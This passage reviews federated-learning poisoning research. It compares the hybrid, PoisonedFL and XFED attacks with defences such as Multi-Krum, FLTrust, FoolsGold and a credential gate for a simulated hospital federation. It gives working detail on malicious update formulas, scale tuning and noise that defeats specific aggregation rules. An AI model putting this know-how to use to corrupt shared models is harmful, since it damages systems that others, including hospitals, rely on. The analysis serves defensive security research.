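Full compromise may also deprive the model of honest data. At 30%, the attacker takes over 1,020 of the 3,400 writers, whereas a hybrid attacker takes over at most 17. Attack impact includes any accuracy lost for this reason. The effect is probably small, because the remaining 2,380 writers still hold about 470,000 images, and an average round includes 17 or 18 honest clients either way. Full compromise removed the same share of honest clients on CIFAR10, where the impact under Multi-Krum was only half a point higher than with five compromised clients. Training on the 2,380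 writers without any attack would show how large the effect is, but Mozaffari and his co-authors do not report such a run.

The quality of the synthetic images is a more likely cause. Seventeen average writers hold about 3,360 images, or 54 per class, compared with 25 per class for the CIFAR10 attacker with five compromised clients, so a shortage of images to learn from is not the whole explanation. But the images lack variety, because they come from at most 17 writers. (One passage in the paper gives 4, 7 and 11 writers instead of 4, 11 and 17, in which case the images came from even fewer.) Yet going from the smallest to the largest number of compromised writers raised the impact under Multi-Krum at a 30% malicious rate by only 0.3 points, so if variety is the problem, adding a dozen writers is not enough to fix it.

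How the attacker imitates honest clients may matter more. On CIFAR10, the attacker divided its synthetic images using the same Dirichlet distribution and setting that gave honest clients their uneven mixes of classes, and the average number of images per client also matched. On FEMNIST, honest clients differ in their handwriting, but the attacker again varied the mix of classes. With five images for each of 62 classes, an injected client received 310 images on average, over 50% more than an honest one. The stand-in updates therefore had a good chance of resembling honest updates on CIFAR10 and a smaller chance on FEMNIST.

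If this hypothesis is right, the CIFAR10 results overstate what a hybrid attacker could do to a real system, because real attackers do not know how the differences between clients arose. But the experiments do not isolate this factor, because the number of classes, the model and the training schedule also differ between the two datasets.

### How often the server draws too many malicious clients

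The malicious rate describes the whole client population, but an aggregation rule processes updates only from the clients in the current round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) studies this difference. The malicious rate can be well within a rule's tolerance across the population but exceed it in some rounds. Even if such rounds are rare, at least one becomes likely over a long training run.

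If the server draws 25 clients and a share r of the population is malicious, the chance of drawing at least k malicious ones is approximately

Σ C(25, i) · rⁱ · (1 − r)²⁵⁻ⁱ, with the sum running from i = k to 25.

Here C(25, i) is the number of ways to choose i clients out of 25. The formula treats the draws as independent, which slightly overstates the probability of extreme counts in a finite population.

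With k = 13 malicious clients, the attacker has a majority and controls the median. With 12, Krum's condition fails, because 25 is not greater than 2 × 12 + 2. With 11, Multi-Krum can't keep any updates, because the most it can keep is 22 − 2 × 11 = 0. The table shows how many such rounds to expect in the 2,000 rounds of CIFAR10 training. For FEMNIST, with 1,000 rounds, the numbers are half as large.

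| Malicious rate | Rounds with 11 or more malicious clients | Rounds with 12 or more | Rounds with 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| 20% | 11 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 30% | 196 | 88 | 35 |

When 30% of clients are malicious, about 1.7% of rounds have a malicious majority and 4.4% don't meet Krum's condition. At 10%, the chance that any round in the run has a malicious majority is about one in 3,000.

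A single such round can ruin a model. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, trained models with 25 clients, five of them malicious, and gave each client a 10% chance of taking part in a round. A round then has 2.5 clients on average, and if clients join independently, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in about 7% of rounds. Standard training with robust aggregation rules collapsed during the first pass over the CIFAR10 data.

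The proposed remedy is for the server to store the latest contribution from every client and apply the robust rule to all of them, including those from clients absent from the current round. The malicious share of contributions then never exceeds the malicious share of the client population. However, the server must store a model-sized vector for each client, and contributions from clients that rarely take part become outdated. In the CIFAR10 experiments with 1,000 honest clients, each client would take part only about once in 40 rounds.

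Maric and Abbas point out that a violated condition does not always lead to failure. Multi-Krum's results against blind fakes on FEMNIST are an example. At a malicious rate of 30%, about 44 of the 1,000 rounds should contain at least 12 malicious clients. In a round with exactly 12 blind fakes, each has 11 identical neighbours, which is as many as Krum's score includes, so the fakes would all score zero, the best possible score. The model still reached 85.6% accuracy.

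Mozaffari and colleagues do not describe what their server did in such rounds. Under a literal reading of Multi-Krum's selection condition, the server cannot select any updates when 11 or more are malicious, so it may have left the model unchanged. Skipping a tenth of the rounds would reduce accuracy only slightly. A real server could not do this reliably, because it could not identify which rounds to skip.

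The median doesn't use the malicious count, so it lacks this protection. Its FEMNIST model still reached 74.4% accuracy against blind fakes at a 30% malicious rate. Malicious clients first form a majority after about 57 rounds on average, so the model may have reached its best accuracy before then or recovered afterwards.

### Failures at 10% happen within the guarantee

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how many clients a server must draw per round to be safe from malicious majorities. If training lasts T rounds and the server wants to be safe throughout with probability p, it is enough to draw

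ln(4T/(1 − p)) / D + 2 clients, where D = −½ ln(4r(1 − r)),

with the fraction rounded up. D measures how far the malicious rate r is from one half. It shrinks to zero as r approaches one half, so the required number grows without limit. For 2,000 rounds and a probability of 99%, the formula gives 29 clients at a malicious rate of 10%, 63 at 20% and 158 at 30%.

The hybrid experiments drew 25 clients, which is far too few at a 30% malicious rate, so some of the damage may come from draws that happened to include too many malicious clients. At a 10% rate, 25 is slightly below the 29 given by the formula, but the formula is conservative, and the direct calculation shows that malicious majorities practically never occur. Allouah and colleagues ran a test on part of FEMNIST with 30 malicious clients out of 150. Training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients.

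Unlucky draws therefore cannot explain the results at 10%. In virtually every round, the number of malicious updates was within the range covered by the guarantees of Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. With one compromised client and 110 injected ones, the CIFAR10 models still lost between 35 and 54 points under these rules.

The guarantees are not wrong, because they never promised high accuracy. Allouah and colleagues prove that training with a good robust rule ends with a remaining error of order

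(b/n) · (σ²/K + ζ²).

In this formula, b is the number of malicious updates out of n per round that the rule must tolerate, and K is the number of training steps a client takes per round. σ² measures the random noise in a client's gradients, and ζ² measures how much the clients' data differ. More local steps reduce the noise term, and accuracy under the stronger attacks improved when Allouah and colleagues raised K from 5 towards 35. An average CIFAR10 client in the hybrid experiments already takes about 35 steps per round, so most of the remaining error probably comes from differences in the data.

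However, heterogeneous data can lower the breakdown point of training itself to 1/(2 + B²), where B measures how fast the clients' disagreement grows as the model moves away from the best one. A malicious rate of 10% would exceed that limit if B² were greater than 8. Mozaffari and colleagues did not measure B, so the 10% rate may have exceeded the limit for the CIFAR10 models.

A real server would also have more trouble staying within the guarantee, because it has no count of the malicious clients in each round. *SWB-DM* (2026), a paper on another robust aggregation rule, instead sets Krum's tolerance to the average number of malicious clients per round, rounded down, which is two for 25 clients and a malicious rate of 10%. But 46% of rounds contain three or more malicious clients, and in those rounds a trimmed mean that removed only two values from each end would be vulnerable to blind fakes.

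At a malicious rate of 10%, the server would have to be set to tolerate 11 malicious clients out of 25 for a 99% chance that their number never exceeds the limit over 2,000 rounds. On FEMNIST, Allouah and colleagues similarly assumed up to 11 malicious clients among 26, although only 10% of the population was malicious. With a limit of 11 out of 25, the trimmed mean keeps just three values for each parameter and Multi-Krum keeps no updates. The smallest possible robustness coefficient κ rises to 11/3, or about 3.7, from 0.16 with a limit of three.

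Besides giving its server the exact count, the hybrid study assumes that every client is equally likely to take part. Real phones are often offline, whereas injected clients run on the attacker's own machines and can be available all the time. Maric and Abbas give the expected malicious share among participants as

r·a / (r·a + (1 − r)·h),

where a and h are the probabilities that a malicious and an honest client take part. If injected clients are always available and honest ones a third of the time, a malicious rate of 10% in the population becomes 25% among participants. In 2,000 rounds of 25 clients, about seven would then have a malicious majority. For such a system, 10% is no longer a safe rate.

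### The blind and hybrid attacks differ in more than data

The gap between blind fakes and hybrids reflects both the stolen data and the difference in attack method, because the blind attacker uses Cao and Gong's formula and the hybrid attacker uses DYN-OPT.

The experiment with copied photographs partly isolates the effect of the images, because the attacker used DYN-OPT throughout and changed only the images. Under the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, replacing the copies with diffusion images raised the impact by 29 to 46 points, while the gap between blind fakes and the hybrid attack was only 8 to 16 points. Under these rules, DYN-OPT by itself is therefore no stronger than the blind formula, and much of the hybrid attack's strength must come from the varied images.

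Under Multi-Krum, where even the copies did more damage than blind fakes, the attack method may explain more of the gap. A blind attacker could send much smaller steps towards the useless model instead of huge updates that the filter rejects. The distance between an update close to zero and the honest average is about the length of that average. On heterogeneous data, this can be less than the distance between a typical honest update and the average, so Multi-Krum might accept the small steps. Mozaffari and colleagues did not try this, so their results for blind fakes under Multi-Krum may understate what an attacker without data can do.

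The confusion can also hide a benefit from the stolen data. Under norm bounding on FEMNIST, the hybrids did barely more damage than blind fakes. The stolen data may have been useless, or the hybrid attacker may have gained something from them and lost about as much because its pushes were less consistent. It recalculates its direction each round, while the blind attacker always pulls towards the same point.

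Comparing hybrids with full compromise avoids this problem because both use DYN-OPT, although the number of honest clients still differs. To properly separate the effect of the attacker's knowledge from that of its method, an experiment would need two more attackers: one that uses DYN-OPT with images unrelated to the clients' data, and one that has stolen data but uses it only to set the scale and direction of the blind formula.

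## Attacks that succeed without stolen data or without coordination

The hybrid attacker steals data from a few real clients and has all the malicious clients in a round send the same update. Two other attacks each omit one of these steps and can still defeat robust aggregation rules. PoisonedFL uses only injected clients and no honest data, while XFED uses compromised clients that never communicate with one another.

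### Pushing the same way for thousands of rounds

PoisonedFL grew out of a measurement by Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. They recorded whether the malicious updates pushed each parameter up or down, and how often that direction changed between rounds. On handwritten digits with the trimmed mean, the blind attack MPAF reversed its push on more than 35% of parameters in every round, compared with the 50% expected if directions were chosen at random. This is surprising because MPAF always pulls towards the same base model. A likely reason is that the pull on a parameter reverses whenever it overshoots its target.

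In another experiment, the attacker used an attack by Fang and colleagues and was given every honest client's update. For roughly the first 1,000 rounds, only about 10% of the directions changed each round, and the model's error was high. The share later rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

Suppose an attacker pushes a parameter by one unit in each of 6,000 rounds, and honest clients don't correct it. The parameter moves 6,000 units if the direction never changes, but typically ends up about 95 units from where it started if the direction has a 40% chance of reversing each round.

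A PoisonedFL attacker therefore picks a direction for each parameter at random before the attack and never changes it. In round t, every malicious client sends

c · ‖wₜ − wₜ₋₁‖ · (v ⊙ s).

The vector s gives the chosen direction for each parameter, +1 or −1. The middle term is the distance the shared model moved in the last round, so malicious updates scale with the model's steps. The unit vector v sets the relative size of the change to each parameter, c is a scale factor, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

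The attacker works out v and c from the shared models the server sends to every client. To find v, it takes the model's last change, subtracts its own last update rescaled to the same length, and takes the absolute value of each entry. This roughly shows which parameters honest clients are changing most.

The factor c starts at 8. The attacker counts how many parameters have moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. If the server had filtered out every malicious update, about half would match by chance. If the count is no higher than chance would explain, the attacker multiplies c by 0.7, with a minimum of 0.5. In a model with a million parameters, a 50.12% match is enough to rule out chance at the paper's 1% significance level, so the attacker reduces c only when the server is blocking almost all malicious updates.

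Xie and colleagues found that moving an accurate model far enough in a random direction lowers its accuracy almost to chance. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which way honest clients are moving the model, even though a random direction does little to oppose their progress in any one round.

### Results for PoisonedFL

The experiments used five datasets and 1,200 genuine clients, to which the attacker added 240 fake ones. Malicious clients therefore made up 16.7% of the total; the paper's figure of 20% is relative to the number of genuine clients. The server drew 10% of all clients in each round, or about 144, of whom 24 were malicious on average. A majority would require 73 malicious clients, which is so unlikely that unlucky draws cannot explain the results.

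The table gives the model's final accuracy on CIFAR-10. The five informed attacks had access to every honest client's update, and the table shows the result of whichever did the most damage. The three more recent defences are FLAME, which groups updates by angle and discards outlying groups; FLDetector, which removes clients whose updates don't fit their own history; and FLCert, which trains several models on separate groups of clients and combines their predictions by vote.

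| Defence | No attack | Strongest informed attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 65.3% | 55.0% | 65.2% | 10.0% |
| Median | 65.5% | 45.5% | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 65.3% | 46.6% | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| Norm bounding | 65.0% | 37.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| FLAME | 62.5% | 56.7% | 63.0% | 19.9% |
| FLDetector | 65.5% | 10.0% | 65.5% | 10.0% |
| FLCert | 62.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% | 10.0% |

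Across all five datasets and nine methods, including plain averaging, PoisonedFL reduced the model to guessing or nearly so in 29 of 45 cases. On CIFAR-10, 60 fake clients (a malicious rate of 4.8%) were enough to break every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. The attack was weaker on Purchase, the shopping dataset, where it raised the error under FLAME only from 12% to 28%. Against the trimmed mean on Purchase, it did less damage than the attack by Fang and colleagues.

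Multi-Krum rejected most of the malicious updates. On the Purchase dataset it accepted about a third of them, but these all pushed the model in the same direction, and the model ended up ten times as far from its starting point as it did under the MPAF attack.

Choosing the right update size mattered more against some defenses than others. When Xie and colleagues replaced the adaptive scale with a fixed factor of 100,000, the attack worked about as well against the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, but much less well against Multi-Krum and FLDetector. Blind fakes showed the same pattern, because their huge updates still affect the result under the first three defenses but not under Multi-Krum.

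The attack therefore needs no stolen data, but it still uses information about honest clients. It became much weaker against Multi-Krum when the attacker spread the push equally over all parameters instead of estimating v. The attacker can learn from the shared model some of what the hybrid attacker learns from stolen photographs.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could reconstruct training data from the shared models of the first 40 rounds. A classifier trained on the reconstructed digits reached about 90% accuracy. But when fake clients used these digits to run the attack by Fang and colleagues against the median, the error was 4.71%, compared with 4.72% without an attack. Even with access to every honest update, that attack raised the error only to 8.43%, so better data would not have helped much.

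A server that knew about PoisonedFL could look for clients whose updates never change direction. This check worked until the attacker reversed the direction of a random set of about 8% of the parameters in each update, making the reversed changes negligibly small. The server could also look for identical updates, but the attacker could add different random noise to each one. On CIFAR-10, enough noise to hide the fake clients still left the model's accuracy close to random guessing, so malicious updates do not have to be identical to succeed.

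*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) cites PoisonedFL as a reason for defences to use information from earlier rounds. But FLDetector, which judges clients by their history, classified all the PoisonedFL clients as honest because their updates were so consistent from round to round.

### Compromised clients that act alone

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan study attackers who cannot coordinate, because they consider it impractical to control a large network of hacked devices. They call an attack non-collusive if each compromised client prepares its update without sharing information, directly or indirectly, with other compromised clients or an outside control server. Each client may use its own data, the shared models it has received, and any code the attacker installed beforehand.

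This definition rules out communication but allows a common plan. For example, phones infected with the same malware all follow the same instructions and receive the same shared models.

Each compromised client first trains normally and obtains an honest update u. In the stronger of the attack's two versions, it then sends

u − μ · u/‖u‖.

This is the honest update shortened by μ, or reversed if μ exceeds its length. The formula resembles the hybrid attacker's, but each client starts from its own honest update instead of a shared benign reference.

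The client estimates μ from the shared models of the last eight rounds. For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the median absolute deviation, which measures how far the changes typically lie from that median. μ is the length of the resulting vector. Mouri and his co-authors reason that, after enough rounds, the shared model's steps are about as large as the distances between honest updates, so a shift of this size should not look unusual. Multipliers from 2 to 10 in place of four gave similar results, but a multiplier of 100 made the attack fail against several defences.

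The six datasets are four image collections, the Purchase data, and motion-sensor readings from 30 people's phones. Most experiments had 30 to 200 clients, with 20% of them malicious and all of them taking part in every round. The data was spread evenly over the clients, except for the sensor readings. The paper measures an attack's impact by the average accuracy over the last tenth of training.

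The next table gives that impact on CIFAR-10 in percentage points. The four coordinated attacks pooled the honest updates of all the compromised clients, and the table shows only the strongest. Clipped clustering shortens long updates and averages the larger of two groups. SignGuard groups updates by their shares of positive and negative values, FreqFed uses frequency analysis, and FoolsGold penalises similar updates.

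| Defence | XFED | Strongest coordinated attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 26.12 | 34.56 | 38.16 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.22 | 52.40 | 50.85 |
| Multi-Krum | 21.93 | 22.44 | 3.48 |
| Clipped clustering | 63.21 | 20.14 | 5.57 |
| SignGuard | 28.42 | 16.93 | 7.23 |
| FreqFed | 29.86 | 17.24 | 5.34 |
| FoolsGold | 53.56 | 12.73 | 10.55 |
| FLAME | 67.53 | 62.15 | 8.85 |

The attack in *XFED* is stronger than its rivals mainly against the newer defences, although the paper describes it as stronger in almost all cases. Against the three older rules at the top of the table, the best coordinated attack did more damage, though sometimes only slightly. On handwritten digits, the attack by Fang and colleagues also did more damage, with an impact of 14 points against the median and 21 against the trimmed mean, compared with 12 and 15 for XFED.

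Multi-Krum limited XFED's impact to between 10 and 22 points in all experiments where every client took part. This may be partly because uncoordinated clients don't send identical updates, which would lower their Krum scores. In a larger simulation on Purchase, with 10,000 clients and 100 drawn per round, the impact under Multi-Krum rose to 40 points. But one of the four coordinated attacks reached 42 points there and blind fakes reached 45, perhaps because some rounds contained more malicious clients than the server allowed for.

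Independent attackers can succeed because their malicious updates still point in roughly the same direction. When clients hold similar data, their honest updates are similar, so the updates remain similar when each attacker reverses its own. On handwritten digits, XFED's impact stayed about the same as the data became more uneven across clients, even though uneven data would be expected to make the attackers' updates less similar.

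The experiments do not show how much coordination helps, because the coordinated attacks also differ from XFED in how they choose the size of their shift. Mouri et al. credit XFED's advantage mainly to how it chooses that size. A direct test would run XFED twice, once as designed and once with all the compromised clients sending the same averaged update.

### Comparing updates with trusted data

All these defences judge clients' updates by comparing them with one another or with earlier ones. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, instead gave the server a small set of clean training examples, called the root dataset. In each round, the server trains the current model on these examples and obtains its own update g₀. It gives each client's update gᵢ a trust score,

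Sᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)),

where the cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point apart. The server then rescales every client's update to the length of g₀ and averages them, weighted by their trust scores.

For example, suppose the server's own update is (1, 0). An honest client with different data sends (3, 4). Its cosine with the server's update is 0.6, so it enters the average as (0.6, 0.8) with a weight of 0.6. An attacker who sends (−5, 0) gets a weight of zero. An attacker who sends (1, −10) gets a weight of about 0.1 and can still push the second parameter down weakly.

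FLTrust does not need an honest majority because trust comes from the server's data. Cao and colleagues reported that with fewer than 100 clean examples and 60% of clients malicious, a digit classifier had an error of 4%, the same as with plain averaging and no attack. The attackers in that test had tailored their updates to FLTrust.

Xie and colleagues found that PoisonedFL raised FLTrust's error on handwritten digits from 3.4% to 88.7% and lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65% to 11%. On Purchase, malicious updates each received slightly more weight on average than honest ones (0.008 versus 0.007 of the total). Comparing client updates with the server's own apparently does little to favor honest clients when the server's update comes from so few examples.

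*XFED*, by contrast, found FLTrust the most reliable defence. None of the attacks, including PoisonedFL, lowered FLTrust's accuracy by more than about 12 points. The size of the root dataset does not explain the disagreement, because the server had 100 randomly chosen examples for digits and CIFAR-10 in both papers. Client participation does not explain it either. All clients usually took part in XFED's experiments, but PoisonedFL also lowered FLTrust's accuracy by less than 4 points in the simulation with 10,000 clients.

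Training length is a more likely explanation. The digit experiments ran for 6,000 rounds in the PoisonedFL paper and 275 in the other, and the CIFAR-10 experiments ran for 10,000 and 255. An attack that adds up small pushes should do much less in a run 20 to 40 times shorter. This could also explain why Multi-Krum collapsed under PoisonedFL in one paper and lost only 3.5 points in the other. Mouri and his co-authors instead blame PoisonedFL's sensitivity to its settings. Varying only the number of rounds would help settle which explanation is right.

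FLTrust also depends on representative root data, which in both papers came from the same source as the clients' data. When Mouri and his co-authors drew a growing share of the root examples from a single class of Purchase, FLTrust got worse both with and without an attack.

| Share of root data from one class | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under XFED |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73.9% | 65.1% |
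| 50% | 68.5% | 58.3% |
| 70% | 61.9% | 47.1% |
| 90% | 60.2% | 43.1% |

Multi-Krum kept about 57% accuracy under the same attack, so FLTrust was better only when at most about half of the root data came from one class.

*XFED* also objects that federated learning is meant to keep clients' data off the server. This matters less if the operator can gather a hundred examples of its own, as Cao and colleagues proposed. But for private messages or medical records, an operator may have no lawful way to collect even a small representative set. Mouri and his co-authors recommend FLTrust where such data exist, and otherwise Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. The second recommendation is hard to reconcile with the hybrid attack, under which Multi-Krum lost at least 35 points when 10% of clients were malicious.

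### Whether newer rules do better

Papers that introduce a defence usually test it against only a few attacks. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 defences and 15 attacks under the same conditions, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with both similar and heterogeneous data. The table shows average accuracy over eight model poisoning attacks for some of the defences. DnC finds the direction in which updates differ most and removes the updates furthest along it.

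| Defence | Introduced | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | – | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 2017 | 57.2% | 64.6% |
| Median | 2018 | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 2018 | 59.1% | 61.8% |
| Norm bounding | 2019 | 77.9% | 65.4% |
| Bucketing with Krum | 2020 | 38.5% | 41.1% |
| FLTrust | 2020 | 92.0% | 72.0% |
| DnC | 2021 | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| FLAME | 2022 | 76.6% | 67.4% |
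| SignGuard | 2022 | 74.2% | 65.6% |

Newer rules did not reliably beat older ones, and Bucketing with Krum did worse than no defence. FLTrust came first on both datasets, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its clean data from the same source as the clients' data. Among the defences without such data, DnC beat the median by 11 points on digits but by only one on CIFAR-10, where the median also beat FLAME and SignGuard.

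Simple attacks were often the most damaging. Random noise and reversed updates ranked with the attack by Fang and colleagues as the strongest overall, partly because some defences are designed to detect subtle irregularities and don't protect against large, crude changes. Zhang and colleagues found that almost no defence remained effective on heterogeneous data. They did not test the hybrid attack, PoisonedFL or XFED, so even the best averages in the table may be too optimistic.

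Attackers can also adapt to a new rule once it is published. Yang and colleagues broke FLAME and centered clipping with attacks designed around how each one filters or shortens updates. They broke FLDetector with an attack not tailored to any rule. FLTrust may be vulnerable too. In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) concentrated existing attacks on a small part of the network and more than doubled the error on average across a set of defences that included FLTrust.

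### How far the three attacks can be compared

The settings differ too much to rank the hybrid attack, PoisonedFL and XFED by their numbers. The next table compares the main CIFAR-10 experiments.

| | Hybrid attack | PoisonedFL | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients before any injection | 1,000 | 1,200 | 50 |
| Malicious rate | 5% to 30% | 16.7% | 20% |
| Clients per round | 25 | about 144 | 50 |
| Rounds | 2,000 | 10,000 | 255 |
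| Data | Uneven | Slightly uneven | Even |
| Accuracy used | Best at any point | Final | Average of last 10% |

The choice of accuracy measure alone could change how the attacks rank. Mozaffari and colleagues used the best accuracy reached at any point in training to measure the hybrid attack. PoisonedFL takes time to build up, so that measure might show hardly any loss from it.

Similar attacks gave very different results. Xie and colleagues tested a version of the hybrid attacker's method in which the attacker could see every honest update, and Multi-Krum lost about 10 points on CIFAR-10. Mozaffari and colleagues measured a 60-point loss at a malicious rate of 20%. More uneven data in the second study probably explains some of the difference, since the first study found that informed attacks could do more damage when honest updates varied more.

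The results show that robust aggregation can fail without stolen data and without communication between malicious clients. Stolen data still seem to help most against Multi-Krum when training is short, because the attacker must quickly find an update that the filter accepts. Identical updates also help in that setting. But an attacker with thousands of rounds can learn an acceptable update size from the shared model and persist in one direction, and a compromised client can get a harmful direction by reversing its own honest update. The successful attacks all get enough influence past the aggregation rule, and their effects add up, either across the clients in a round or from one round to the next.

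## Checking identity as well as updates in a hospital federation

The defences discussed so far check only the updates that clients send. If the legitimate participants are known organisations, the server can also check each client's identity. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) compares the two approaches in a simulated group of hospitals that train a model to predict whether a patient will die in hospital.

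The data come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patient records from one hospital system. The model uses seven facts about each admission, such as the patient's age, type of insurance and number of diagnoses. Tertulino and his co-authors divided 546,028 admissions unevenly among ten simulated hospitals. In one of the random divisions, the smallest hospital held 8,653 admissions and the largest 105,576, and death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%. All ten hospitals took part in each of the 50 rounds. From round 10, 2, 5, 10 or 15 injected clients joined them, so that 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of all clients were malicious.

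Only 2.2% of the admissions ended in death, so a model that predicts survival for everyone is right almost 98% of the time. The study therefore uses AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the model tends to rank survivors as higher risk than patients who died. With plain averaging and no attack, the shared model reached 0.874. Models that hospitals trained alone averaged 0.852, so an attack that lowers the shared model's AUC by more than about 0.02 leaves the average hospital worse off than if it had never joined.

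### How the gate works

For the identity gate, an accountable issuer, such as a licensing board or health ministry, checks a hospital's licence and signs a digital credential that ties the hospital's cryptographic key to an expiry date. In every round, the hospital trains as usual, sends its update to the server and records a fingerprint of that update in a public registry. The registry accepts fingerprints only from hospitals with a valid credential, and the server combines only updates that match an accepted fingerprint. An attacker can still create any number of keys but cannot get credentials for them.

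The gate's guarantee comes from access control, so it does not depend on what the fake clients send. During training, the registry rejected all 15,785 submissions from injected clients. The guarantee requires an honest issuer whose signing key is safe, secure cryptography, a reliable registry, and a server that combines exactly the admitted updates. If a careless or corrupt issuer certified hospitals that do not exist, fake clients could pass the gate.

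The registry in this study runs on a blockchain, but the gate would work without one. As Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge, the server could exclude fake clients just as well by checking ordinary digital certificates from the same issuer. The blockchain lets the hospitals verify for themselves who was admitted, which is useful if they don't trust the server's operator. Recording the fingerprints added about 1% to training time on a local test machine. Estimated fees for a ten-hospital round were $28 on the main Ethereum network and $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

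### Fake hospitals with real records

In the most realistic of the study's attacks, each injected client trains the current model in the normal way on 5,000 real records from an honest hospital, but with every label reversed, so that deaths count as survivals. Like the hybrid attack, this combines fake identities with real data, but it doesn't adjust the resulting update to the aggregation rule.

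The table gives the AUC after 50 rounds, averaged over three random seeds. Norm clipping here shortens long updates to the median length in the round. The server configured the median, trimmed mean and Krum for the expected number of fakes, within each rule's limits.

| Defence | 5 injected clients (33%) | 10 injected clients (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Norm clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
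| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity gate with plain average | 0.872 | 0.873 |

At 33%, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum did slightly better than the gate. The gate admitted every honest update, so it didn't cause the difference. Plain averaging lost accuracy over many rounds even without an attack, and stopping earlier largely closed the gap.

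At 50%, the three robust rules failed completely. The ten fakes made up only half of the 20 clients, but their updates were more alike than the hospitals' were. Krum favours updates that are close to their nearest neighbours. With 20 clients, the server could allow for at most eight malicious ones, so each score covered an update's ten nearest neighbours. If the two groups are well separated, those ten are the nine other updates in the same group and one from the other group. Krum therefore favours the tighter group, here the fakes, which were all training towards the same reversed labels.

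A model with an AUC of 0.113 separates the classes well but ranks them in the wrong order, so inverting its scores would give an AUC of 0.887. An operator with a modest set of labelled records would notice this quickly, but could mistake a model that had only lost some accuracy for one trained on difficult data.

### FoolsGold and the noise that defeats it

FoolsGold was the only defence without an identity check that withstood this attack at 50%. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh introduced it in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018). They assumed that honest clients send different updates because each has its own data, while fake clients send similar ones because they share a goal. FoolsGold therefore gives less weight to clients whose updates are similar, whereas Krum favours them.

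The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent since training began. It then measures the cosine between every pair of these histories, which is close to 1 when they point the same way. Client i starts with the weight

αᵢ = 1 − (its highest cosine with any other client).

The server reduces the penalty for a client whose closest match looks more suspicious than it does, so that an honest client isn't penalized for resembling a fake one. It then divides all the weights by the largest one, replaces each weight α with ln(α/(1 − α)) + 0.5, and clips the results to between 0 and 1. The last step pushes most weights to 0 or 1.

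Suppose the hospitals' histories have a cosine of 0.9 with one another, the fake clients' histories have a cosine of 1 with one another, and the two groups' histories are unrelated. The hospitals start with a weight of 0.1, which rescales to 1, and the fakes remain at 0. Now suppose the fakes add enough noise to lower their cosine to 0.5. Their starting weight rises to 0.5, which rescales to 1, and the hospitals' 0.1 now rescales to only 0.2. The last step turns 0.2 into −0.89, which the server cuts to 0, so the fakes control the whole model.

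In the hospital study, when the fake clients all sent the same random vector, FoolsGold gave them no weight and kept the AUC at 0.888 even at a malicious rate of 60%. When five fake clients each added independent noise to that vector, their combined share of the weight rose from about a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26, and the AUC fell to 0.464.

The attacker must match the amount of noise to the aggregation rule. If the noise is σ times as large as the shared vector, the expected cosine between two fakes' vectors is 1/(1 + σ²). At a σ of 1, the cosine is 0.5, and the fakes defeated FoolsGold. At a σ of 0.3, it is 0.92, and FoolsGold withstood ten fakes. Ten identical fakes defeated Krum, but at a σ of 1 the fakes were too far apart to score well, and the AUC stayed at 0.897. No single noise level in the tests beat every rule, so keeping the rule secret could help against this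 attack.

Fung and his co-authors had tested FoolsGold against noise. Two fakes added opposite noise to their updates, which cancelled in the sum but made the fakes look different. This defeated FoolsGold when it compared all the parameters, but not when it compared only the 10% or fewer with the most influence on the model's predictions. Tertulino and colleagues left out this refinement. It would probably not have helped in their study, because they added equally strong noise to every parameter, and the expected cosine between the fakes is then 0.5 on any subset of them. The noise did not hinder their attack, whose only aim was to damage the model. The attackers in Fung's tests had to make the model confuse one particular class with another, and noise in the important parameters interferes with that.

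FoolsGold also needs at least two malicious clients to compare, so it can't stop an attacker who controls only one. Fung and colleagues note this limit and suggest combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum to address it.

### Real hospitals that send poisoned updates

An attacker who takes over a real hospital also gets its credential, so the gate still admits the hospital's updates. Tertulino and his co-authors excluded this case from the gate's guarantee but tested it separately. In the test, the one or two largest hospitals reversed the labels on their own records from round 10 on, with no injected clients. The table shows the AUC for each of the three seeds under plain averaging, and the mean for both rules.

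| Hospitals that flip their labels | Gate with plain average, each seed | Gate with plain average, mean | Gate with median, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.886, 0.874, 0.480 | 0.746 | 0.894 |
| Two | 0.810, 0.219, 0.204 | 0.411 | 0.893 |

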